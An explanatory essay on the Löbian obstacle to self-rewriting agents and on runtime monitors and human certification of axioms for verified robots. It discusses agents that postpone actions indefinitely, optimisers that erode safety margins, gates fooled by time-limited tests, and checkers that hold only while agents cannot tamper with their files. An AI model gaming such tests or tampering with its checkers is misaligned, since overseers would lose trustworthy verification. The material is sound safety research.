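Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple model of such an agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component can suggest another action only with a formal proof, in some theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

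In this model, building a successor is an action like any other. Leaving the code alone also counts as building a successor, because it creates an identical one for the next moment.

Suppose agent A is considering building agent B, which has the same design and also uses T. Safe(b) means "action b is at least as good as the fallback".

1. By reading B's code, A can prove in T that B will either take its fallback or take some action b for which T proves Safe(b).
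2. To approve B, A has to prove in T that whatever B does is safe.
3. The fallback is no problem. For any other action, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b). A doesn't know which action B will find, so it needs this for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b).

So A could approve B only if T had already proved every possible action safe, including driving into a wall at full speed. The fallback would then have to be the worst action available.

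There is nothing wrong with B. The designers approved A because they believed T's theorems, and the same argument would justify B. But A can't make that argument in T, because the argument depends on T being sound.

Löb's theorem still allows A to accept a particular proof it has in front of it. If A could stay in charge and check each of B's proofs before B acted, it would never need the general principle. The obstacle arises when A has to approve proofs it hasn't seen, for instance because A will no longer exist once it has rewritten itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses the Vingean principle, a requirement from the 2013 draft that a theory of tiling allow for successors whose choices the first agent can't predict.

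### Seven rewrites

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the uniform reflection principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the principle needed in step 3. All these theories are consistent if a large enough set exists.

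The successor can then approve an agent that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this very satisfactory. A human designer can go up this sequence by adding axioms, but the agents can only go down it.

Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. An agent could begin with T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, and choose a successor at any finite stage, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice limits how many rewrites remain. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so no starting point allows an endless chain.

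### The procrastination paradox

The trouble comes from T's inability to prove its own reflection principle, but a theory that has its own reflection principle as an axiom is inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. One can construct such a theory, and Fallenstein and Soares show how its inconsistency could mislead an agent without anyone noticing a contradiction.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons as follows:

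1. If I do nothing, my successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway.
2. What my successor proves is true.
3. So the button will get pressed in either case, and I can safely do nothing now.

The agent does nothing. It reasons the same way at each later moment, so it never presses the button. Each step looks sensible, and the informal argument assumes only that the agent trusts its successor's reasoning.

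An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't take step 2, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle has to let an agent approve harmless rewrites without letting it postpone acting forever.

The descending theories pass this test. An agent that uses T₇ may leave the button to a successor that uses T₆, but an agent that reaches T₀ has no reflection principle left and has to press the button itself. Agents can therefore postpone pressing it only as many times as they can rewrite themselves.

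### Counting steps instead of theories

Another device from the 2013 work, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory has a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. Its special axioms say, for each formula φ:

*If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

So the theory asserts a slightly weaker version of whatever it proves, which is enough for some goals. Let φ(κ) be "nothing bad happens in the next κ steps", and let each agent act only if it can prove φ(κ) about its action. The first agent knows that its successor will have such a proof. If κ > 0, the axiom implies that nothing bad will happen in the κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. If the present step is also harmless, then all κ steps are. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The first agent has therefore proved φ(κ), and the successor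 can approve its own successor in the same way.

A person outside the system can see that the theory is sound if its other axioms are true. When κ is 0, the special axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the special axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and therefore so are all the theorems. By induction, every theorem is true whatever number κ stands for.

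The agents can't complete this last argument themselves. They prove safety for κ steps without knowing what κ is, but they can't conclude that safety holds for every number of steps, because κ occurs in their axioms. The goal also has to be divisible into steps. "The button gets pressed eventually" isn't divisible in this way, and for κ = 0 the theory gives no reason to trust a successor's proof that the button gets pressed. An agent with that goal would have to press the button itself, as it should.

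Model polymorphism uses a hierarchy of ever larger sets instead of a number. Fallenstein and Kumar worked on this in the prover HOL4 in 2015. Assuming that a very large set exists, they first obtained the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" for ordinary HOL by building a model of HOL inside HOL and ensuring that φ meant the same inside the model as outside. A system that replaces itself repeatedly needs an infinite hierarchy of such sets, with each level supporting trust in reasoning that assumes a lower one. HOL4 can't prove that this hierarchy exists, so somebody has to accept all of it as an assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar developed the reasoning principle that a self-replacing system would use, but they didn't build such a system.

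A third approach restricts what the agents have to prove. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves a limited reflection principle for the next. The principle covers statements of the form "for every t, F(t)", where a program can check F(t) for any given t. An example is "up to time t, the machine has not destroyed the world", if a program can compute how the environment behaves. An agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapted this to agents that maximise their total reward over time, as long as later rewards count for less and all the quantities are rational and computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" has the wrong form, so the limited principle doesn't support the argument for delaying the press.

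### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be almost certain that its own reasoning is sound, even though it can't prove that it is.

In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those probabilities, and be nearly right about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system is slightly wrong about some sentences, such as G, "the probability of G is less than 1". If G's probability were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. G's probability would then be 1, which is a contradiction. G's probability is therefore exactly 1, but the system is wrongly certain that it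 is less than 1. The system is also certain that the probability is above 0.99, 0.999, and every other given number below 1, so the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

This is an elegant way around Tarski's limit, but Demski and colleagues point out that the system is not computationally feasible. Fallenstein also found that the procrastination paradox arises in it, much as it does for agents that rely on proofs. Evidently, an agent with enough confidence in its successor can put off pressing the button without being able to prove anything about that successor.

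Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. It is computable, at least in principle. Its standard is that nobody with limited computing power should be able to make unlimited money by betting against these probabilities while risking only a limited sum. Demski and colleagues start from this framework because it handles self-reference well, but they list several gaps. Its early probabilities can be almost anything. At any given time it has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it covers. So it assigns no probability to a complete description of its own probabilities, and the decision rule they want to use requires one.

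Their 2025 paper also gives tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

An example from the paper shows how such an agent might fail to trust itself. The agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that its other choice is red. Then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 on average, and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it chooses red. It would earn more if it rewrote itself to always choose green.

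If the agent instead chooses all its responses at once, this can't happen. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world rewards only behaviour, and not the code that produces it. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes one big decision and never has to trust a later one.

Another of their theorems covers agents that choose one response at a time without knowing their other choices, but it requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must not expect its choices to clash as they do with the two buttons. The agent must also rate its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present all their results as preliminary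 sketches.

Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that the agent would not choose to change itself. The theorem could also hold for an agent with a false belief about its brakes.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a machine that rewrites itself based on proofs predates the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One part acts on the environment, and the other searches for proofs that rewriting the program would bring more utility than leaving it unchanged. When the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

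The searcher can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't slip in a step that doesn't follow. Its axioms come from the designer, and they describe:

- the *hardware*, for example that a counter holding the address of the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere;
- the *initial program* itself;
- the *environment*, for example a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
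- the *rewards and costs*, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives;
- the *utility function*, which the machine tries to maximise.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and the axioms. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting for an alternative isn't worth it.

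The qualification "given the utility function and the axioms" is crucial, as the robot with the braking axiom of 4 m/s² shows. It starts 0.8 m from an obstacle and, at 2 m/s, stops with at least 0.1 m to spare. Suppose its utility function rewards speed and heavily penalises collisions. A Gödel machine could prove from the robot's axioms that the robot would still stop in time at 2.15 m/s, since it would need 0.215 m to react and about 0.578 m to brake. The machine would then have good reason to rewrite itself to drive the robot faster.

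The proof would be correct, but the robot would have almost no margin. Before the rewrite, braking above about 3.3 m/s² was enough, but afterwards the robot needs about 3.95 m/s². On the wet floor, where it gets only 2 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s instead of 1.26. A machine that relies on an axiom to optimise tends to use up the safety margin that would have made an error in the axiom harmless.

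Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful, for example because its axioms are too weak. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, since people could do little better with a rewrite whose usefulness nobody can prove. The Löbian obstacle makes that reply less convincing, because people who believe the axioms can see that a successor of the same design would be safe, even though the machine can't prove it.

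Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines in two ways. First, the machine can't show that a successor with the same theory is consistent. Second, it can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, because it can't prove that its present theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine's proof checker might accept anything, including, by luck, the best possible plan. Schmidhuber's theorem that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal would also hold for a machine that never made one.

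### Work from 2026

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask the broader question of whether any automatic procedure can correctly decide which updates are improvements. They call such a procedure a gate, and require that it always finishes. In the basic example, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a useless update or rejects a real improvement. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem in Lean.

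A gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement avoids the first mistake, if the proof system is sound. But it misses infinitely many real improvements, because a program can list every update the gate would accept, while no program can list every real improvement. Recognising an improvement may require knowing that the old program never halts. This limit differs from the Löbian obstacle, because a stronger theory might prove more improvements but could never prove them all.

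A gate that tests a finite number of candidates, each under a time limit, can reliably pick out improvements, but only in the score achieved within that limit. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over many rounds. For example, a program that can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit, scores 0. If each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another however long it runs, then after five updates its test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

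*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, because the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification.

A more practical answer is to check every proof separately. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code while they work on theorems in Lean. A fixed program outside their control rechecks each final proof with a trusted copy of Lean, regardless of what the agents report about their own success. It rejects proofs with gaps and protects its own files against changes. Nobody needs to prove in advance that the next version of the agent will reason well, because a bad proof will fail the check.

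This gives up some of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, since the agent can't improve the checker. It also replaces a logical problem with a security problem, because the approach depends on keeping the agent away from the checker's files. But engineers know how to work on security problems, and this seems the better choice for an agent that produces proofs.

### Can belief in soundness stay outside the logic?

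Rogers's *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021) argues that the obstacle results from asking a logic to guarantee that its own theorems are true, which no logic can do. A logic's symbols have no meaning until somebody connects them to things in the world. Whether its theorems are true depends on that connection, which is not part of the logic. A chess program whose rules omit castling, for example, will validly derive false conclusions about some positions.

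So Rogers says that every agent that acts on its reasoning already assumes, from outside L, that L is sound. An agent with this belief can accept any proof in L, whoever produced it. The agent can't prove the belief, but it can test the belief against experience and revise it when it fails. Rogers thinks this removes the obstacle.

A commenter replied that "you just get a new system, L'", which consists of L and the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L' can trust agents that use L, but it can't trust agents that use L', including itself. The agent could instead believe that L and this very belief are sound together, but then Löb's theorem would normally make the whole system inconsistent.

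Rogers answered that the first agent doesn't need to care what its subordinate believes. If the subordinate provides a proof in L, the first agent can rely on that proof because of its own belief about L. Both agents may hold beliefs that go beyond L, as long as they accept only proofs in L.

This works for one handover but not for two. Suppose A builds B, and B must decide whether to build C. If B accepts only proofs in L, it needs a proof in L that C will be safe. The natural argument is that C acts only on what L proves, and that what L proves is true, but L cannot prove the second claim. So B won't build C. If B may also use its belief that L is sound, it is acting on proofs in L′, which A's belief that L is sound doesn't cover. A would also need to believe that L′ is sound, which leads to the same sequence of theories as before.

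Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 draft but disputed their relevance, arguing that any definition of trust by which an agent can't trust itself must be a bad one. The commenter kept asking for the design of an agent that would behave differently, but the exchange didn't produce one. The commenter later regretted insisting on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. But changing the definition doesn't give B a way to justify building C.

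Rogers's point about testing is more useful for domain axioms. Whether a wheel delivers 4 m/s² cannot be determined within L, so an agent is right to measure its braking and correct the figure.

### What a certified starting theory changes

If people examine T and certify that it is sound, they can use the argument that agent A could not: every agent in the chain acts only on proofs in T or takes its fallback, and T's theorems are true. The whole chain is then safe, however long it is, as long as no successor has a worse fallback than its predecessor. If a person approves each rewrite, the agents don't need a reflection principle, because the person supplies the missing step. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, but this is not evidence that the human's judgement will be good.

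If the agents must rewrite themselves without asking anyone, a certificate for T does not help them. People would have to build their confidence into the axioms. People could certify T₇, which allows seven rewrites, or the theory with κ, which allows any number of rewrites but only for goals that divide into steps. Either way, people justify the starting theory from outside, and Löb's theorem still limits what the agents can conclude from it.

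The certificate also has to cover more than logic, because a Gödel machine's theory T includes the designer's axioms about hardware, environment and rewards. If the braking figure is false, so is the claim that "whatever T proves is true". Each successor that inherits T also inherits that figure, though it may have different wheels, move faster or run on another floor. People who certified 4 m/s² for the first robot in a dry warehouse have not certified it for those conditions, and the successor cannot learn from a proof in T that the conditions have changed.

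## What are the axioms of a robot's control system, and which can the robot test?

A robot may be able to detect by measuring that its wheels or its floor have changed, which it can't learn from a proof. Measuring works better for some domain axioms than for others. Some concern quantities the robot measures many times a second, while others concern people it hasn't met yet, the computer that does the measuring, or what the designers counted as harm.

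### Six kinds of assumption

| Kind | Example | Evidence before use | Test while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Speed falls at the rate at which the robot brakes | Mechanics, test drives | Compare predicted with measured motion |
| Actuator limits | The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Braking trials on various floors, with various loads and worn tyres | Only when the robot brakes hard |
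| Sensor error and delay | Position is right to within 0.1 m, and the robot reacts within 0.1 s | Calibration against a better instrument, timing analysis | A clock can reveal delay, and a second sensor may reveal error |
| People and other machines | Nobody approaches faster than 1 m/s | Observation of the site, traffic data | One faster person refutes it |
| Software and hardware | The processor runs the program as written | Verified compilers, hardware tests | Partly, with a separate device |
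| Specification | The only harm that matters is hitting something while moving | Accident records, the people affected | None |

The tests in the last column can miss a false axiom. If a floor allows braking at only 2 m/s², a gentle stop at 1 m/s² will look exactly as it would on a dry floor. Two cameras in the same fog may agree and both be wrong.

### A verified obstacle-avoidance controller

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a broad class of controllers keeps a wheeled robot from running into things. They used differential dynamic logic, which describes systems where a computer makes separate decisions while physical quantities change continuously. The theorems have the form

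A → [α]S

which means that if A holds at the start, every run of the program α ends in a state where S holds. Here α describes the physical motion as well as the controller. It repeats two stages:

1. The controller makes a choice. It may always brake, and if the robot is standing still it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if the distance to every obstacle passes a test.
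2. The robot moves for at most ε seconds according to its equations of motion. Then the controller chooses again.

For obstacles that stand still, the test is

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, b its least braking and, in this formula, A its greatest acceleration. The first term is the braking distance. The second covers the worst case, in which the robot passes the test and then accelerates for the full ε seconds before it can react. It adds the distance the robot covers in that time and the extra distance it needs to brake from the higher speed. If A is 0, the formula gives 0.7 m for the robot with the braking axiom of 4 m/s², just as simple arithmetic does.

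The proof shows that d is always greater than the braking distance, v²/(2b), so the robot can always stop on its current curve. Braking preserves this inequality because it shortens the braking distance by at least as much as the robot moves. The test ensures that accelerating preserves it too.

The theorem for stationary obstacles makes these assumptions:

- The robot starts from a standstill and drives only forwards, along arcs.
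- It brakes at b or more when told to, and never exceeds its limits on acceleration and turning.
- The controller runs at least once every ε seconds.
- The robot knows its own position and speed, and the positions of the obstacles, exactly.
- The robot is a single point. Designers can allow for its real shape by enlarging the obstacles.
- The obstacles do not move.

If obstacles can move, nobody can promise that there will be no contact at all, because a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove "passive safety", which means that the robot touches nothing while it is moving. They assume only that no obstacle moves faster than V, and the test becomes

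d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The new terms add up to V times the longest time the robot could need to stop.

### The price of a weaker assumption

Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions with imperfect sensors and brakes. The table applies their formulas to the same robot, with v = 2 m/s, b = 4 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Assumptions | Distance needed |
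|---|---|
| As listed above | 0.76 m |
| Speed readings may be off by 0.1 m/s | 0.82 m |
| Position readings may be off by 0.1 m | 0.86 m |
| Reaction may take 0.2 s | 1.03 m |
| Brakes may deliver only half of b | 1.31 m |
| Obstacles may move at 1 m/s | 1.38 m |
| Half braking and moving obstacles | 2.46 m |

The separate effects of weak brakes and moving obstacles sum to about 1.2 m, but the two together add 1.7 m, because a robot that takes longer to stop also gives a person more time to walk towards it.

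Designers can't assume the worst about everything. In one of the paper's examples, a robot 0.25 m from a door frame may drive at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if somebody might approach at 1 m/s. Another robot, faster but slower to react, is not allowed to move at all if obstacles can travel at 2 m/s. A robot that never moves would count as safe, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that theirs can reach a goal. Those proofs need further assumptions about other people. For example, the robot can cross an intersection only if nobody blocks it for ever.

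### How ModelPlex turns a proof into a monitor

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof covers a real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe a way to check the model's adequacy while the machine runs, using a monitor that a theorem prover derives from the verified model.

The most obvious monitor would check the safety condition itself, but an alarm that sounds when the robot touches something is useless. Checking whether the robot can still stop isn't enough either, since once the answer is no, braking can't prevent the collision. ModelPlex instead checks whether the robot is still behaving like the model. It works as follows:

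1. Start with a verified model, whose program α describes one round of control and motion.
2. Write x for one set of readings and x⁺ for the next. The formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) means that at least one run of α leads from the first set to the second.
3. Before anyone switches the robot on, have the prover try to prove this formula. It can't finish, because the answer depends on the readings, but it can replace the program's choices and equations of motion with their solutions until only arithmetic is left.
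4. Use the arithmetic that the prover could not settle as the monitor.
5. While the robot runs, put the actual readings into the arithmetic and check whether it holds.

For a robot that is braking in a straight line and hasn't yet stopped, part of the result would be

0 ≤ t ≤ ε and v⁺ ≤ v − bt

where t is the time between the two readings. The first part tests the axiom about delay, and the second tests the one about brakes. The prover also supplies a proof that whenever the full monitor condition holds, the model could have produced those readings.

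ModelPlex produces three monitors of this kind. The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any command the verified model doesn't allow with a fallback, such as braking. The main controller can therefore be unverified software, including software that uses machine learning. The *model monitor* compares successive readings as described above and triggers the fallback if it finds a mismatch. The *prediction monitor* triggers the fallback early if the robot could become unsafe before the next check when its motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount.

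If the robot started in a permitted state and every pair of readings so far has passed the model monitor, the proof guarantees that the robot is safe now. After a mismatch, the proof no longer applies. A bad command does no harm because the fallback replaces it before it takes effect, but a physical mismatch has already happened by the time the sensors show it. In that case, the fallback is certain to work only if the prediction monitor was satisfied beforehand and the real motion stayed within its stated bound, which is another domain axiom.

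### The computer under the monitor

A monitor is a program, so it also depends on the computer that runs it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed much of this problem by generating verified machine code from verified models. Their code handles rounding errors by calculating with intervals that are sure to contain the exact number. They still have to trust the cores of two provers, a hand-written parser and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the unverified controller can't write to the monitor's memory, because otherwise a bug in the controller might disable the check meant to catch it.

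Their program replaces a bad command with a safe one, but it only signals an error if the environment doesn't match the model.

Their example also shows how much a robot's safety depends on the choice of model. The model assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which Bohrer and colleagues justify by pointing out that their robot is slow relative to its braking power. The robot may therefore drive whenever its distance from an obstacle is at least its top speed times ε. For a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s and the braking axiom of 4 m/s², machine code that correctly translates this model would allow driving when the robot is only 0.2 m from a wall, although it would need 0.7 m to stop.

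### Would the robot notice a wet floor in time?

Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 2 m/s². The robot could detect this by measuring its speed relative to the floor. Wheel sensors may not provide that speed, because a locked wheel stops turning while the robot slides, so the robot would appear to have stopped. It needs another sensor, such as an accelerometer or a laser that measures the distance to a wall.

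Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, note that a car's controller can estimate such a shortfall only after the fact, from the difference in speed. That is too late for this robot. It starts to brake at 2 m/s, 0.6 m from the obstacle. After 0.1 s its speed should be at most 1.6 m/s, but it is 1.8 m/s, so the monitor detects a mismatch. The robot now needs 0.81 m to stop and has 0.41 m left. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at 1.26 m/s, as it would have without a monitor.

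Sensor error can delay even this alarm. Suppose the model requires the robot's speed to drop by at least 0.4 m/s every 0.1 s, and readings taken at that interval are 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 m/s. If each reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, the first two fit the model, because the true speeds could have been 2.1 and 1.7. The second and third, taken alone, also fit, because the true speeds could have been 1.9 and 1.5. So a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings may never detect the problem.

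The 2018 paper therefore also describes monitors that use information from earlier readings. The first pair of readings fits the model only if the true speed at the second reading was 1.7 m/s. The true speed at the third reading should then have been at most 1.3 m/s, but a reading of 1.6 m/s means it was at least 1.5 m/s. This monitor detects the mismatch after 0.2 s. Its guarantee still assumes that the sensors' errors never exceed their stated limits.

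To find out in time, the robot has to brake hard before it needs to. A short test in open space would show that it decelerates at only 2 m/s². The theorems of Mitsch and colleagues hold for every positive b, so the robot could use the new figure in its distance test without a new proof. If it then approaches the obstacle at a steady speed, it has to be moving slower than 1.6 m/s when it is 0.8 m away.

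This replaces the axiom about the brakes with the axiom that the floor ahead is no more slippery than the floor the robot tested. A puddle two metres further on would make that axiom false, and the robot would again find out only by braking on it. A camera might spot the puddle first, but then the proof depends on how reliably the camera detects water. Designers could instead assume a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² everywhere, which is simpler but makes the robot slower on dry floors.

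### "Self-certification"

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes a broader design for systems that check their own assumptions. It uses "self-certification" for techniques that assess whether a system is still within the bounds under which people certified it. The system should detect that it is leaving those bounds and keep the problem from getting worse. Despite the name, Fisher, Collins and colleagues don't expect the system to recertify itself.

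The design gives the system a *safety model*, which records the limits and assumptions from its certification, and a *self model*, which describes its parts and how they should behave. A decision-making program compares the two. If a sensor is supposed to report 20 times a second but starts reporting only 10, the self model makes the fault easy to detect. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect.

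Fisher and colleagues' main example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its status to its operator at least once a second. Its self model contains the axiom that the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When health checks find that the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and is therefore violating the requirement. But the axiom implies only that the aircraft can't send or can't receive, and they themselves add that only receiving may have failed. The mistake is on the cautious side, but it could lead to an unnecessary emergency landing, so people have to check a monitor's axioms too.

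They expect engineers to write the first such monitors by hand, because safety documents are long and informal, and extracting assumptions from them automatically would probably be extremely complex. A monitor will therefore miss any assumption that the documents leave out or the engineer overlooks.

On the wet floor, a robot of this kind could notice that it was braking at 2 m/s² and slow down or stop. Whether it may keep working depends on what people certified. If they certified the figure of 4 m/s², the robot is outside its certified limits. If they certified a procedure for measuring b and adjusting speed, the robot may still be within its limits, but people needed evidence that the procedure works on the floors the robot will meet.

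### Rules as axioms

Some axioms in a control system state what a machine ought to do. They can be written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard form, an action is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it. In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should perform only actions that it can prove permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen and written in a deontic logic.

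A prover can help find conflicts between rules. If one rule requires a car to pull over for an ambulance and another forbids it to cross a solid line, the prover may find a situation in which the car can't obey both. But no sensor can test the rules themselves. Observing a car that follows too closely refutes the claim that every car keeps its distance, but not the rule that every car ought to.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, combines rules with physics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the company Mobileye as a mathematical standard for what every self-driving car must do. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

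vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v is the speed of the car behind, ρ its response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time and b its least braking after it. The car in front has speed w and brakes at no more than c. If the car in front is standing still, w is 0, and the formula is the robot's test for stationary obstacles with the terms rearranged.

The important difference is that c describes somebody else's car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The gap has to be 56.5 m if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², 61.5 m if the limit is 10 m/s², and 81.5 m if that car could stop instantly, for instance by hitting a wall.

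*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the prover KeYmaera X, that cars that follow the RSS rules don't collide in the direction of travel. The project also derived monitors from the model to measure how well the model agreed with a traffic simulation. Such monitors can detect a car that brakes harder than the limit c. They can't determine how hard a car in front might reasonably brake, which depends on how much risk people will accept for shorter gaps.

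*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats this as a social question. It restates RSS in deontic logic as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. The formalisation leaves out the equations of motion so that its conclusions don't depend on them.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, addresses the same gap for safety models of automated driving in general. It lists the minimum assumptions that such models should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate. It doesn't set the numbers, so a developer who follows it has to state a value for c, which at least gives other people a specific value to dispute.

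### Harms outside the model

Passive safety permits a robot to stop right in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", which they take from a 2009 paper by Kristijan Maček and colleagues. It requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. If people move at up to 1 m/s, need 0.5 s to react and then slow down at 2 m/s², the robot needs an extra 0.75 m. No reading from a robot that was only passively safe would have revealed that its specification was too weak, because its monitors' checks would have passed every time it stopped in somebody's way. People have to find such a weakness by thinking about what else could go wrong.

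A monitor derived from a model can check only the quantities in the model. Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. They prove that the monitor stays correct even if things irrelevant to the model change, such as the temperature of the water. Temperature is irrelevant to overflowing, but it matters if somebody puts a hand in the tank, and the monitor will raise no alarm however hot the water gets.

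## How can people certify those axioms as fit for purpose?

Somebody has to decide whether 4 m/s² is a safe braking figure for a particular robot on particular floors, and whether its designers counted the right harms. The argument for having people certify such things has four premises:

1. A proof that a robot is safe holds only if its domain axioms do.
2. The prover can't establish those axioms. It may derive one from others, but then the others need support.
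3. So someone or something outside the proof has to judge the axioms.
4. Accountable people are the right judges.

If all this is true, accountable people should certify the axioms. The wet floor example shows why the proof is only conditional and why rechecking it doesn't help. It is hard to deny that the axioms need an outside judge, since anyone who runs the robot without examining them accepts them anyway. The premise that the judges should be accountable people is contested, because tests, other machines and operating experience could do some of the judging.

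### Tests, machines and operating experience

Braking trials are better evidence about brakes than opinion, but they cover only the floors, loads and tyres tested. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, therefore recommends combining physical tests, which are realistic, with simulation and formal methods. Formal methods are precise but may need a simplified model.

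Independent machines can help too, though each relies on assumptions of its own. A second sensor can expose a faulty one, and a runtime monitor can detect weak braking. Language models might also review the written argument for a system's safety, which is the aim of *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

Operating experience is direct evidence, but it accumulates slowly. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. At SIL 3, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone would take about thirty million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand robots would take more than three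 years. Even then, the record is a good guide only if future floors, loads and people resemble past ones.

A certifier who ignored all this evidence in favour of intuition would do the job badly. But the evidence doesn't determine how much risk warehouse staff should bear for faster deliveries. Somebody has to decide that, and the staff need to know who, so that they can challenge the decision. This doesn't show that people will decide well, but it supports a modest version of the contested premise, in which people make the decision and answer for it, and tests and machines supply most of the evidence.

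### Doubts about logic and doubts about premises

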